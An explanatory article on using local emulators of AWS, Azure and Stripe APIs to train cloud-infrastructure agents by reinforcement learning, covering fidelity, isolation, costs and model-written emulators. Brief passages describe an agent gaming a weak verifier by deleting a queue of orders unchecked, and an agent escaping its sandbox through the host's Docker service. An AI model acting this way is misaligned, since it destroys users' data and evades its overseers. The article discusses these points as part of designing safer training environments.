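# Local emulators of cloud and software-as-a-service APIs for training infrastructure agents

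## What is a cloud emulator, and why would an agent practise on one?

A cloud emulator is a program that imitates an online service such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). It accepts the same requests, keeps track of what they changed, and responds as the service would, but creates nothing in a real account. Software developers use emulators to test their code cheaply. Researchers and emulator vendors now propose using them to train AI agents that set up and run cloud systems.

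A small job shows the kind of work these agents do. A web shop needs somewhere to keep its product pictures, a queue in which orders wait until a program deals with them, and a way to learn that a customer has paid. On AWS, a storage bucket and a message queue cover the first two needs. For the payments, the shop can register a webhook with the payment company Stripe: a web address that Stripe contacts whenever a charge succeeds or fails. Three requests do the job, shown here without login details (S3 is AWS's storage service, SQS its queue service):

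```
PUT /                        to S3, bucket name "shop-pictures"
POST /                       to SQS, action CreateQueue, {"QueueName": "orders"}
POST /v1/webhook_endpoints   to Stripe, url = the shop's address,
                             enabled_events = charge.succeeded, charge.failed
```

The formats come from AWS's reference pages *CreateBucket* and *CreateQueue* and Stripe's *Create a webhook endpoint*. If the request succeeds, S3 returns the code 200 and the bucket's location, SQS returns the queue's address, and Stripe returns a record of the webhook with an identifier and a secret. A well-formed request can still fail. Bucket names in S3's shared namespace must be unique across all AWS customers, so if another customer already has "shop-pictures", S3 returns error 409.

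### How programs and agents reach the cloud

A service's API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests it accepts. *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators* (Mazhar, Alam and colleagues, 2025) counts 97 requests for S3 and 72 for Blob storage, its counterpart on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Few people write these requests by hand. Most use a command-line tool, the provider's web console or a software development kit (SDK), which wraps the requests in functions for a particular programming language. Larger organisations tend to use infrastructure as code, describing the resources they want in files. A tool such as Terraform then compares the description with its record of what exists, plans the changes and makes the API calls.

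*Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that all these routes end in the same provider calls. This makes emulation practical, because a program that answers the calls convincingly can serve the SDK, the command line and Terraform. According to Mazhar and colleagues, a developer only has to change the address the calls go to. The console is the exception, since an emulator of the API does not reproduce the provider's web pages.

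AWS's *Control planes and data planes* also divides most services into a control plane and a data plane. Control-plane calls create, describe, change, list and delete resources, and data-plane calls use them. For example, creating the picture bucket is a control-plane call, while putting a picture into it is a data-plane call. A single control-plane call can trigger many steps. To launch a virtual server, AWS has to find a physical machine with room, allocate network interfaces, prepare a disk, generate credentials and add security rules.

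An emulator skips nearly all of that. According to *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), it handles a request for a virtual server by adding a name, a state and a location to its own records, and does nothing else. The entry cannot run a real workload, but it will appear when the servers are later listed.

An infrastructure agent is a language model that makes such calls itself to reach a goal stated in words. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested agents on SDKs, command lines, infrastructure as code and web portals in a preliminary study, *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025). A year later, Li and colleagues listed agent services from Azure, AWS and Google Cloud for operating and troubleshooting live systems.

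### Why training takes so many attempts

Developers can improve such an agent with reinforcement learning. The agent makes one complete attempt at a task, called a rollout. A verifier, often an ordinary program, then checks the result, such as whether the bucket exists, the queue has the right name and the webhook covers the right events. It gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The environment is reset before the next attempt, because anything left over from an earlier one would change the task. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a training system for coding agents that gives every trial a fresh, isolated environment.

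Failed attempts are raw material here. Rong, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AliyunConsoleAgent*, trained a model to work in Alibaba Cloud's web console with a method that compares attempts at the same task. Each task gets 16 rollouts, each usable reward *r* is 1 or 0, and the learning signal for one attempt is

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that task and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (A second rescaling, across all the tasks in the batch, follows.) Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts succeed. Then *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* about 0.43, so each success gets a signal of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. An agent that learns this way has to keep getting things wrong, on tasks hard enough that it sometimes does.

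It also has to do so in bulk. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on training agents for software engineering, reports that a single model update may need 512 environments at once, for 64 tasks with 8 rollouts each, in training runs that last six to eight days. In the web shop example, the agent would be building hundreds of shops at once, and many of those builds would go wrong.

### Four places to practise

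The cheapest place to practise is a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. If the agent sends a call to create a storage bucket, the mock reports success, and it does so again if the agent repeats the call, because it keeps no meaningful record of either. Developers use mocks to check that their program sends the right calls. A verifier can't use one to check whether the bucket exists at the end, which more or less rules mocks out for this kind of training.

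An emulator keeps state and runs on the developer's own machine. Nine of the ten open-source projects that Mazhar and colleagues examined use one in their automated tests. LocalStack, which sells an AWS emulator and so has an interest in the matter, recommends a separate short-lived copy of the emulator for each run, so that no agent deletes a queue that another still needs. An emulator's weak point is its fidelity, meaning how closely its answers and records match those of the real service. Mazhar and colleagues found differences in 37% of the APIs they compared.

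Some providers run a practice version of their own service. According to Stripe's *Sandboxes*, payments in a Stripe sandbox never reach the card networks, and a coding agent can use a command given on the page to create an anonymous sandbox without registering. Stripe's limits make it hard to use these sandboxes in large numbers. An account can have up to five, according to *Test your integration*, and Stripe's support page on the "rate_limit" error lists a limit of 25 parallel requests per second in test mode, compared with 100 in live mode. Software can create "claimable" sandboxes through an API, but according to Stripe's *Rate limits*, the cap is 50 an hour even on the higher of two tiers, so creating 512 would take more than ten hours. A Stripe sandbox also covers only the payment hook, so the bucket and the queue have to be hosted elsewhere.

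The remaining option is a real cloud account set aside for practice. Each agent should have its own. Li and colleagues give the example of two agents working on the same virtual server, one told to destroy it and the other to destroy and rebuild it. Whichever acts first, one undoes the other's work, and neither learns why its calls failed.

Handing out accounts is a solved problem on a moderate scale. The University of East London manages more than 330 accounts with Innovation Sandbox, an AWS tool that lends them for a limited time and budget. Cleaning accounts for reuse takes more effort. Some resources can't be deleted while others depend on them, and deletion can create new resources, such as logs and database snapshots. AWS's *Account Cleaner components* therefore describes a loop that by default makes three successful passes over the account. If the clean-up fails, the account goes into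 quarantine.

| Place | Cost | Speed | Reset | Fidelity | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock | Almost none | Immediate | Nothing to reset | Low: prepared answers, no meaningful state | None |
| Local emulator | Computing time, sometimes a licence | Fast: no real provisioning | Discard the copy and start another | Partial, and uneven between services | None in the cloud, if the agent holds no real credentials |
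| Provider sandbox | No real payments | Network speed, under tight rate limits | Delete and recreate, within quotas | High for what it covers, with some features missing | Little: test objects stay apart from live ones |
| Dedicated real account | Real charges for everything that runs | As slow as the service itself | Repeated deletion passes, which can fail | Complete | Overspending, and harm to anything the account can reach |

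### What an emulator saves

The first argument for emulators is usually that they save money. Orleans, an open-source project from Microsoft, has 189 tests that together make more than 120,000 calls to Azure's storage services. Mazhar and colleagues report that running these tests 500 times, which they consider reasonable for a large project that tests continuously, cost $74.50.

That is about 15 cents a run, or a little over a dollar per million calls. Saving that much may matter to a small software project, but it is a poor reason to train agents on an emulator. At the same rate, 512 rollouts of a hundred storage calls each would cost about six cents, which is negligible compared with the cost of the processors that train the model.

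Storage calls are cheap compared with other cloud services, though. Servers and databases cost money for as long as they exist, so a rollout that fails halfway and leaves a database running can be expensive. Spending alerts offer only limited protection. AWS updates the billing data behind its budgets at least once a day, but several hundred agents can create many resources in that time, and AWS warns that charges can pass the threshold before the alert arrives.

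Leftover and missing resources do more harm to the training signal than to the bill. Suppose eight rollouts of the web-shop task run on eight separate real accounts, and each is told to name its bucket "shop-pictures" in the shared namespace. The first to request the name gets it, and the other seven get error 409 however well they work. The formula above then rewards whatever the first rollout happened to be doing. This conflict doesn't arise when each rollout has its own copy of an emulator.

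Rong and colleagues, who trained on real accounts, measured the size of such an effect. When their agents worked in parallel on empty accounts, they completed 33.81% of tasks involving Alibaba's virtual servers, mostly because resources that the tasks required did not exist. When the system created those resources before each attempt, the figure rose to 84.39%. About half of all attempts had therefore been failing for reasons that a verifier could not distinguish from the agent's own mistakes.

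The speed argument for emulators is more mixed than their advocates suggest. Real services do impose waits. After deleting an SQS queue, for example, a customer must wait at least 60 seconds before creating another with the same name. But a training system can hide some of the delay. The system in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* prepares the next batch of environments while the model is still updating on the current batch. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service that supplies environments for agent training, reports that faster provisioning did not establish a steady-state speedup in paired training runs. Both systems prepare the environment before the agent starts, but for an infrastructure agent, provisioning is often the task itself. If the job is to create a database and then connect the shop to it, nobody can create the database in advance, so the rollout has to include the wait.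 I expect an emulator to save the most time on such tasks, though neither work tests this.

Emulators are not indispensable. Rong and colleagues worked without one, using a pool of test accounts and, for each of more than 4,000 documented procedures, code that creates the required resources, checks them and then destroys them. With enough accounts and machines, a full pass over one product's documentation took about an hour, compared with about five days when tasks ran one after another on a shared account. But these researchers work at Alibaba Cloud, and few other teams train on a cloud that their employer owns.

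Emulators are attractive because, as Bhatnagar and colleagues put it, agents need "a high-fidelity gym with a no-cost and zero-risk environment". But high fidelity conflicts with removing cost and risk, because both are part of how the service behaves in a real account.

Suppose the shop's owner wants orders handled strictly in sequence. SQS has a queue type for this, but it cannot convert an existing queue, so the owner must either create a new queue alongside the old one or delete the old one and start again. According to AWS's *DeleteQueue* documentation, deletion goes ahead whatever the queue contains, and the messages in it are lost. In a live shop those messages are customers' orders, whereas on an emulator they are invented, or the queue is empty, and the next reset restores everything. If the verifier checks only that the new queue exists, an agent that deletes the old one without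 checking for messages earns the same reward as one that counts them first, and takes fewer steps.

Agents can learn by making mistakes in an environment where mistakes have no consequences, but they may also learn to expect no consequences elsewhere. Whether they do, and whether they act on that expectation in production systems, is an empirical question. It also applies to disposable real accounts, which contain nothing anyone would miss.

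## How does an emulator stand in for storage, compute, messaging and payment services?

An emulator receives the provider's own requests at a different address. The web shop's order queue can serve as an example. The agent's program asks the AWS SDK to create a queue named "orders", and the SDK sends roughly this:

```
POST /
Host:           localhost:4566          (in place of AWS's SQS address)
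X-Amz-Target:   AmazonSQS.CreateQueue
Authorization:  ... eu-west-1/sqs ...   (shortened)

{"QueueName": "orders"}
```

Normally the SDK works out the address from the service and the region. Here a setting has replaced it with port 4566 on the local machine. LocalStack listens on that port, as does Floci, a newer open-source emulator of AWS.

Many services share that port, so the emulator first reads the service and the operation from the headers, then decodes the body. AWS services use several formats. S3 expresses the operation through the HTTP method and path and answers in XML, while current SDKs send SQS requests as JSON. An emulator has to match each format exactly. The documentation for *emulate*, a set of emulators from the hosting company Vercel, covers only an older SQS format, which passes the action as a parameter and returns XML.

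Next, a piece of code called a handler checks the parameters, changes the stored state and builds the reply. A simplified one for this call might look like this:

```
create_queue(request):
    name = request.QueueName
    if name is longer than 80 characters: return error 400
    if name is not in queues:
        queues[name] = { messages: [], created: now }
    return { QueueUrl: local address + name }
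```

Finally, the emulator encodes the reply as AWS would, with the same field names, status codes and error codes, because the SDK uses these to determine whether to return a result or raise an exception. The queue's address in the reply must also be local, since some SDKs send later calls to that address.

How strictly an emulator checks a request can depend on a setting. According to Microsoft's *Use the Azurite emulator for local Azure Storage development*, the Azurite storage emulator normally blocks headers and parameters it doesn't support, but ignores them in "loose" mode. Loose mode may suit a developer who just wants a program to run, but an agent in training would see a request succeed even though part of it had no effect.

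### When the redirection is missing

SDKs send calls to the provider's real address unless something overrides it. Without the override, a call leaves the machine and reaches the real service, which rejects an invented key but carries out the request if the key works.

With Stripe, an agent can easily send a call to the real service instead of the emulator. According to Vercel's *Stripe API Emulator*, Stripe's SDK for Node.js doesn't read its address from an environment variable, so the program has to name the local host when it creates the client. An agent that writes a new script from memory could leave this out. Stripe's *Testing use cases* explains that the API key determines whether a call runs in a sandbox or in live mode. The misdirected call therefore leaves a stray test object in the sandbox or, if the key is live, changes the business's real account.

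Recent AWS SDKs read the service address from an environment variable, but an agent can unset the variable or run a tool that ignores it. Real credentials are also harder to keep away from an AWS client. The SDK can fetch temporary credentials from an address available inside a virtual server rented from AWS, so a training cluster on AWS may unintentionally give an agent working credentials.

The redirection therefore also needs a network block. The block should stop all traffic from the agent, including requests to that internal credentials address, except traffic to the emulator. A forgotten override then causes a connection error, which the agent can read and correct. Removing real credentials is a sensible second precaution, but it doesn't replace the block, because a call with an invented key still sends its contents to the provider.

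### Storage

Storage is the easiest of these services to imitate, because the emulator can keep files on a local disk. When an agent uploads a product picture to Azurite, the emulator saves the bytes, records the picture's name and properties in a small database, and returns the bytes on request. Both the control plane and the data plane work, so a verifier can open the picture as well as check that its container (Azure's word for a bucket) exists.

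Azurite is also simple to reset. According to Microsoft's *Azurite V3*, deleting the data files and restarting clears everything, and an in-memory mode leaves nothing behind when the process ends. In that mode, each copy can by default fill half of the host machine's memory with stored content, so running three busy copies on one machine for parallel training could exhaust the memory unless someone lowers the limit. Sharing one copy among many agents isn't a good alternative, because Azurite does not support many concurrent clients.

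Azure normally puts the account name in the host name, and S3 does the same with the bucket name, but a local machine can't resolve such names, so the addresses need a small adjustment. Azurite moves the account name into the path. For *emulate*'s version of S3, the developer switches the SDK to path-style addresses. LocalStack also accepts path-style addresses for S3 and has its own domain name that resolves to the local machine.

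These emulators tend to lack features for managing and protecting stored files. *emulate* lists ten kinds of S3 request, enough to create a bucket and to write, read, copy and delete files. Mazhar and colleagues counted 97 in the real service. The features *emulate* lacks include bucket policies and versioning. Azurite covers far more of its service, but Microsoft lists soft delete, blob versions, immutability policies and legal holds as unsupported or only partly supported. Operators use these features to prevent mistaken deletions or recover from them, so an agent can't properly practise using them on Azurite.

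### Compute

A virtual server is harder to imitate, because customers rent one to run programs. The lightweight solution described earlier only adds an entry to the emulator's records. The entry can show the state "running", but there is no machine to log in to. If the agent supplies a start-up script with a typo, the error stays hidden because the emulator never runs the script. A verifier can check the server's size, network and labels, but not whether the shop's website works.

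Some emulators run real code for some services. AWS Lambda, for example, runs a short program, called a function, whenever an event such as a new order arrives. Floci runs these functions in Docker containers, which are isolated processes with their own file systems. In outline, the emulator puts the uploaded code into a container with the right language installed, passes it the event, and returns the output or the error. If the agent forgot to include a library, the function fails with a real error message. Floci also uses containers for databases and virtual servers. A container shares the host's operating-system kernel, so it isn't a full virtual server, but it can run a server's start-up script and reveal a typing error in it.

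For an agent that has to get an application working, this difference probably matters more than the number of services an emulator covers. However, containers take time and memory to start, which offsets part of what the emulator was meant to save. Launching them is also a security risk, because the emulator usually needs access to the host's Docker service, and anyone who controls that service can generally take over the machine. If the agent can reach the service too, it can leave its sandbox, so the emulator belongs on a separate machine or behind some other strong barrier.

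### Messaging

A queue's behaviour depends on time. When a worker program receives an order from SQS, the order stays in the queue, but SQS hides it for a period called the visibility timeout, 30 seconds by default. The worker is supposed to delete the order after finishing. If it crashes first, the order reappears when the timeout ends and another worker gets it. This redelivery can cause carelessly written shop software to charge a customer twice.

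Some orders crash every worker that tries to process them. To stop SQS from redelivering these orders forever, the queue's owner can set a maximum number of deliveries and name a second queue, called the dead-letter queue. Once a message exceeds the maximum, SQS moves it there for someone to inspect.

To reproduce this, an emulator needs a timer and a delivery counter for every message, and the link between the two queues. *emulate* lists nine SQS calls, including those that send, receive and delete messages, but not those that change a queue's settings or a message's visibility timeout. Its documentation doesn't describe redelivery or dead-lettering. Its sample configuration creates a queue named "my-app-dlq" (DLQ is the usual abbreviation for dead-letter queue), but without a delivery counter and a link to the main queue, it would work like any other queue.

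Azurite emulates Azure Queue Storage, which, unlike SQS, has no automatic dead-letter queue. Programs that use it check how many times a message has been dequeued and move it themselves. An agent can practise this pattern in Azurite, because Microsoft lists the calls to put, get, peek at, update, delete and clear messages as supported, but it would learn little about configuring SQS.

A team can check any queue emulator before training on it by sending one message, receiving it without deleting it, then trying to receive it again immediately and a third time after the visibility timeout. The second attempt should return nothing, and the third should return the message. An emulator that never hides received messages fails on the second attempt, and one that deletes them on receipt fails on the third. A verifier that only checks whether the queue exists would not detect either fault.

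### Payments and other online services

Developers can test payments against a mock, an emulator or the provider's own sandbox, and the web shop's webhook gives a different result with each.

The mock is stripe-mock, which Stripe publishes and uses to test its own SDKs. It checks that the address exists and that the parameters have the right names and types, then returns a prepared record with some values copied from the request. A new charge for 123, for example, comes back with the amount 123. But stripe-mock stores nothing, so a later request for that charge won't reflect what the program sent, and a verifier would find no record of the shop's webhook. It also can't produce a specific error, such as a declined card, on demand. Stripe has dropped its original plan to make the responses realistic, and warns that any mock of its API may differ from the real thing in "potentially dangerous"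 ways.

Vercel's *emulate* keeps customers, prices and payments in memory, and changes to them trigger webhooks. When a program confirms a payment, the emulator creates a charge and sends two events to the shop's webhook address, one for the payment and one for the charge. It also has a checkout page with a "Pay" button.

Vercel's Stripe emulator still can't host the web-shop task as the first section described it. The shop registers its webhook through Stripe's API, but Vercel doesn't list that call among the emulator's endpoints; developers register webhooks in a configuration file or through the emulator's own programming interface. The shop also needs notifications of failed charges, which aren't among the eleven events Vercel lists. Vercel lists no refund endpoints either. Even the eleven events need testing, since the package's README for version 0.6.0, as reproduced in Pkg Stats' *@emulators/stripe*,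 lists only two, both for checkout sessions. An agent trained on this emulator would see payments succeed, expire or be cancelled, but might never see a card declined.

Stripe's own test mode fills that gap. It supplies special card numbers that cause particular failures, simulates disputes and payouts, and lets developers move time forward to see a subscription renew. It also keeps some awkward features of the live service. For example, search results lag behind recent changes, so Stripe warns developers that repeating a creation request because the new object hasn't appeared in a search can create duplicates. An emulator that searches its own memory would not show this delay unless its developers added it.

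The older version of Stripe's test mode shares some settings with live mode, so a change an agent makes in the test-mode dashboard can affect real customers. The newer general sandboxes isolate their settings completely, which makes them better for training. The quotas described earlier still apply to them, and Stripe tells developers not to run load tests in its testing environments. Resets are also slow, because a sandbox is unusable while Stripe deletes its test data.

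*emulate* handles other online services the same way, including GitHub, Slack and the telephone service Twilio. Its Twilio emulator sends no real text messages, but a test can call a special local address to simulate a message's arrival or change its delivery status. These controls help task designers, but the real API doesn't have them, so the agent shouldn't be able to reach them.

### What programmers can generate and what they must write

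Emulator developers can generate some of their server code from the machine-readable specifications that providers publish for many of their APIs. These specifications, often in a format called OpenAPI (formerly Swagger), list each request with its parameters, their types and the possible replies. SDK developers generate client code from the same files.

The second version of Azurite was entirely handwritten, and Microsoft found that updating it by hand was inefficient and prone to bugs. For the third version, Microsoft built a generator that reads a modified copy of the specification behind its SDKs. The generator produces data types for each request and reply, code that decodes requests and encodes replies, and an empty handler for each operation. Programmers then fill in the handlers and write the storage layer underneath.

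An emulator should at least return a recognisable error for calls it hasn't implemented. Until early 2025, Azurite returned status 500 (internal server error) for such calls. It now returns 501 (not implemented). Many programs retry after a 500, and an agent might keep retrying for the rest of a rollout.

Most of the knowledge of the service goes into the handlers. A specification can state that a queue's name is text, but it usually can't express how earlier calls affect later ones. The simplified handler at the start of this section would let an agent delete the "orders" queue and recreate it immediately, whereas SQS makes customers wait 60 seconds. Someone has to know that rule and write it into the handler. Bhatnagar and colleagues describe a widely used emulator that lets a customer delete a virtual private cloud (an isolated network inside AWS) that still contains an internet gateway.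 AWS refuses the deletion because the gateway depends on that network.

An emulator with generated decoding and no handwritten rules would be much like stripe-mock, which uses Stripe's specification to stay current with every new method and field but doesn't try to reproduce the API's behaviour. Accurate formats are therefore weak evidence that an emulator behaves accurately.

Generated code also ties an emulator to one version of the API. If a request specifies a newer version than Azurite's, Azurite returns an error, so updating an SDK can break a working setup. If a request specifies an older version, Azurite tries to handle it as its own version would, and the agent may not notice the difference.

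### How much of the cloud emulators cover

Bhatnagar and colleagues counted the calls that Moto supports. Moto is an open-source library that imitates AWS, and LocalStack has used it as a backend. They looked at four services:

| AWS service | Calls in the API | Calls in Moto | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC2 (virtual servers and networks) | 571 | 177 | 31% |
| DynamoDB (database) | 57 | 39 | 68% |
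| EKS (managed Kubernetes, for running containers) | 58 | 15 | 26% |
| Network Firewall | 45 | 5 | 11% |
| Total | 731 | 236 | about 32% |

The total is weak evidence about AWS as a whole, since EC2 alone accounts for 78% of the calls in the sample. It probably also understates how useful Moto is, because developers presumably add the most popular calls first. But gaps can still limit training. For Network Firewall, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that an emulator could create a firewall but not delete one, so an agent could not practise cleaning up there.

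Most of the more recent figures are counts of services. In 2025, Bhatnagar and colleagues reported that LocalStack supported 95 of more than 240 AWS services. LocalStack reported more than 100 in March 2026, although which ones are available depends on the customer's plan. Floci advertises 47, all free. It also reports passing all 1,925 of its SDK tests, which is good evidence only for the calls those tests make. Moto's *Implemented Services* lists the endpoints Moto implements for each service, and LocalStack publishes similar catalogues for AWS and Azure.

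An emulated service can count as supported while doing very little. The service list for MiniStack, another new AWS emulator, is unusually explicit about this. According to the list, MiniStack issues security certificates without validating anything, stores web firewall rules without enforcing them, and returns placeholder findings from its security scanner. A team choosing an emulator would learn more by listing the calls its own tasks need and trying each one, including deletions and calls that should fail, than by checking which services are supported.

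### LocalStack's new terms

Until March 2026, anyone could download LocalStack's Community edition and run any number of copies without an account. In December 2025, LocalStack announced that it would merge this edition with its commercial one, require an account for the combined product, and mark the open-source repository as inactive. The company said that accurate emulation had become more expensive to maintain and that it knew little about its many anonymous users.

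The first version of the plan also limited automated use with credits, and the free plan included none. Developers objected, as InfoQ (2026) reported that February, and LocalStack's head of developer relations suggested the company would probably revise the scheme. LocalStack's published revision includes automated testing in every plan without a credit limit, subject to a fair usage policy. The free plan excludes commercial use, and open-source projects can apply for free access to the paid features. The change took effect with the March release, which won't start without a valid token.

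For large-scale training, the token causes more trouble than the price. A run with 100 model updates and 512 environments per update would start 51,200 copies of the emulator, each of which has to activate its licence. According to LocalStack's *Auth Token*, a copy shuts down if activation fails. The training software has to detect this and discard the attempt, or it will penalise the agent for a licensing problem. The announcement of the new terms gives no figure for fair use and doesn't mention AI training, so a company planning a run of this size would be wise to ask LocalStack first.

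The token also conflicts with the network block. When a copy of the emulator can't reach the licence server, it uses an offline activation that must be renewed every 24 hours, but a training run can last a week. A practical solution is to run the emulator in its own container with access to the licence server, and the agent in another container that can contact only the emulator. This also prevents the agent from reading the token.

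The alternative is to stay on an old Community release such as 4.12, which still runs without a token. LocalStack advises against doing this long term, because the old release will receive no security fixes and will increasingly differ from AWS's current behaviour. LocalStack has a commercial interest in that advice, but the points are fair. Researchers would fix the version for a training run anyway, to keep the environment the same from start to finish, so the differences from AWS matter more when they reuse the release a year later. Missing security fixes are a concern from the start if the agent is skilled at finding software flaws.

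Newer projects are competing for the users LocalStack has lost. Floci has the permissive MIT licence and needs no token. Its comparison page lists LocalStack Community's licence as "Restricted / BSL", which doesn't fit LocalStack's statement that the source code of earlier versions remains openly available. Floci also claims to use 13 MiB of memory when idle, compared with 143 MiB for LocalStack. At those figures, 512 idle copies would use about 6.5 GiB instead of 71.5 GiB, before any containers start. The saving is useful but not decisive for a team that can afford to train a model.

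Upkeep is the harder problem for a young project. Bhatnagar and colleagues report that LocalStack's coverage took more than 800 contributors and 10,000 code changes over ten years, and AWS keeps adding services. They propose having a language model write the emulator from the provider's documentation.

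## Can language models build or play the part of an emulator?

A language model can help with emulation in two ways. It can write the code for a learned emulator before training starts, so that ordinary software answers the agent's calls. It can also act as a model-simulated tool, inventing a plausible reply to each call without any emulator code.

Suppose an agent creates the web shop's "orders" queue and lists the shop's queues forty calls later. A learned emulator reads the list from its stored records, while a simulating model has to find the creation in the transcript and work out whether any later call deleted the queue. A learned emulator also tends to make the same mistake every time, so a developer can find and fix it, but a simulating model may answer a call correctly in one rollout and wrongly in the next.

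### From documentation to state machines

Bhatnagar and colleagues start from the provider's documentation, which is detailed because customers can't use the service without it. The manual for the EC2 API alone is more than 4,000 pages long. Their method has the model use this text to fill in a much more restrictive form, rather than turn it straight into a program.

The first stage sorts the documentation. AWS's manuals follow a fixed template, so an ordinary parser can split them into one bundle per resource type, containing that type's calls, parameters and error codes. The model then has less text to process at once. Azure and Google Cloud scatter the equivalent information across web pages, which makes this stage harder.

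In the second stage, the model describes each resource as a state machine, with a set of stored values and the calls that can change them. It builds each call from four primitives. *Read* fetches a stored value, *write* changes one, *assert* stops the call unless a condition holds, and *call* triggers a change in another resource.

The worked example is a public IP address, which makes a machine reachable from the internet once someone attaches it to a network interface (the virtual counterpart of a network card). According to the example documentation, the address and the interface must be in the same region, and customers can't delete an address that is still attached. Slightly tidied, the specification looks like this:

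```
public_ip
    stored values: status, region, nic

    CreatePublicIP(r):
        write(status, ASSIGNED)
        write(region, r)

    AssociateNIC(n):
        assert(region == n.region)
        call(n.AttachPublicIP(this address))
        write(nic, n)

    DestroyPublicIP():
        assert(nic is empty)
        write(status, IDLE)
```

Suppose an agent creates an address in "us-east" and attaches it to an interface there. The regions match, so the first assertion passes. The *call* line then records the address on the interface, and the *write* line records the interface on the address. If the agent now tries to destroy the address, the second assertion fails because the address still records an interface, and this stops the deletion. Without that assertion, the deletion would succeed and the interface would still point to a deleted address. The agent would also not learn that it has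 to detach an address before deleting it.

The specification lacks a detach call because the example documentation describes interfaces on another page. References to other resources are common, so a program first maps which resources depend on which. The model then writes the state machines one at a time, leaving stubs for resources it hasn't reached, and fills in the stubs during a final linking pass. That pass also matches each failed assertion to one of the provider's error codes.

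A specification can follow the grammar and still make no sense, so it next goes through consistency checks that the researchers wrote by hand. Every resource that another depends on must be present. A call that only describes a resource must not change anything, a creation call must not delete the new resource's parent, and a deletion must leave no children behind. The model corrects any part that fails. An interpreter, which engineers build once, then runs the finished specification.

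The last stage, alignment, is a form of differential testing that runs the same calls on the emulator and the real cloud, because documentation can be vague or out of date. The tests are based on the assertions. In their slides, Bhatnagar and colleagues use the rule that a subnet (a section of a private network) must have a size between /16 and /28, where a higher number means fewer addresses. This rule divides requests into those that are too large, allowed or too small, and one test from each group can replace thousands of random ones. Each test of a rule breaks only that rule, so a mismatch points to the faulty line. The model then receives both results, attributes the mismatch to an error in the specification or the documentation, and repairs the emulator.

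Alignment can't find every error. A rule missing from the specification creates no groups to test, so alignment finds the gap only if a test program happens to behave differently on the two systems. The researchers aim to get the most frequently used paths right and don't promise completeness.

### Twelve traces

The prototype used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published comparison left out alignment and tested the prototype against an emulator that the same model wrote directly as code from the same documentation. Both ran 12 traces (sequences of calls), four in each of three scenarios, and the researchers compared the responses with those of the real cloud.

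| Scenario | State machines | Direct code |
|---|---|---|
| Provisioning resources | 100% | 50% |
| Updating their state | 100% | 0% |
| Edge cases | 75% | 25% |

The state-machine emulator therefore matched the cloud on 11 traces, while the directly written one matched it on 3. The directly written code left out attributes that later calls needed. It accepted a /29 subnet, which is too small, and deleted a private network without checking for gateways. The previous section described the same deletion fault in a handwritten emulator.

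The emulator's most instructive error involved StartInstances, the call that boots a stopped virtual server. The researchers sent it to a server that was already running. They report that AWS returns the error "IncorrectInstanceState" in this case, but the emulator reported success. A program that sends this call presumably treats the server as stopped, and the success message confirms that mistake instead of correcting it. The server is running afterwards, as the program expects, so a verifier that checks only whether it is running would give an agent full marks despite the mistake.

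The comparison is decent evidence that the restrictive form prevents mistakes, since both emulators came from the same model. It is much weaker evidence of how accurate a learned emulator would be in general. With four traces per scenario, a single trace moves the score by 25 points. The prototype accepts all 673 calls in EC2, DynamoDB and Network Firewall, and 12 traces can exercise only a small part of them. Bhatnagar and colleagues also report that alignment improved the results significantly, but they give no figure. They compare their emulator with LocalStack and Moto only on coverage, so it is unclear whether the emulator is more accurate than a good handwritten one.

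### The cloud gym so far

Project Vera's February 2026 post *No More Manual Mocks* (Bhatnagar et al.) describes a "cloud gym" for training agents as a future possibility.

The same project site now offers working emulators. According to Project Vera's *Vera AWS*, its AWS emulator passes 187 of 260 command-line tests, compared with 122 for LocalStack. The tests come with the emulator, so its developers may have tuned it to them. Project Vera's *vera gcp* describes a companion that imitates Google's virtual-server service and supplies a fake access token, so an agent needs no real credentials. These emulators could form the base of a gym, but it would also need tasks and verifiers, and a trained agent to show that it works.

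*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) comes closer to that. The system, developed at Amazon, generates a task, its environment and its verifier together. In an appendix, the researchers apply it to cloud tasks on an emulator of a cloud API, but their main experiments use databases of business records.

Yiming Qiu, one of the emulator's authors, has also helped propose training agents on the real cloud instead. In this proposal, by Li and colleagues, many sessions would share resources that are already running, but each agent would see only its own part. This would keep the provider's real behaviour and avoid some of the waiting. So far they have tested the coordination layer on six Azure calls and have not trained any agents with it.

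That small test exposed a limit of the state-machine method. When two sessions added different subnets to the same network at the same time, Azure accepted one and rejected the other because an operation on the network was still in progress. Changes have no duration in the published grammar, so it would need to be extended to express this conflict or SQS's 60-second wait.

### Repairing an emulator until it passes

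Alchemy, which makes an infrastructure-as-code tool, took a different approach in August 2026. It already had a large collection of tests that AI agents had written and run against live AWS. Some test the control plane by creating a resource, confirming through AWS's own API that it exists, changing it, deleting it and checking that it is gone. Others test the data plane by deploying a function that stores a file or sends a message.

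Alchemy's *Looping the Generation of Local Emulators* describes how the company copied Floci's code and ran the same tests against it. A test that passes on AWS but fails on the emulator reveals a discrepancy and shows how to reproduce it. Agents then repair the emulator until the test passes. They are not allowed to loosen the test or add a workaround to Alchemy's own product. For example, one test requires a function to start sending its response before it has finished running. Floci held the response until the function finished, so the test failed and an agent fixed the emulator.

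Alchemy reports that the emulator now covers 219 resources in about 39 AWS services and passes 396 tests. More than half of those tests are for four services (105 for DynamoDB, 51 for S3, 31 for Step Functions and 19 for Cognito). The other 190 are spread over about 35 services, an average of between five and six each. The full collection has thousands of tests, and Alchemy plans to make the emulator pass the rest.

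This is stronger evidence than a check against documentation, because AWS itself supplied the right answers. But a passing suite covers only what somebody thought to test, and Alchemy's tests come from a tool that generally creates and deletes resources in a sensible order. An agent in training may instead delete a network before its contents, or attach an address in the wrong region. An emulator that wrongly allows these actions will still pass the suite if no test covers them.

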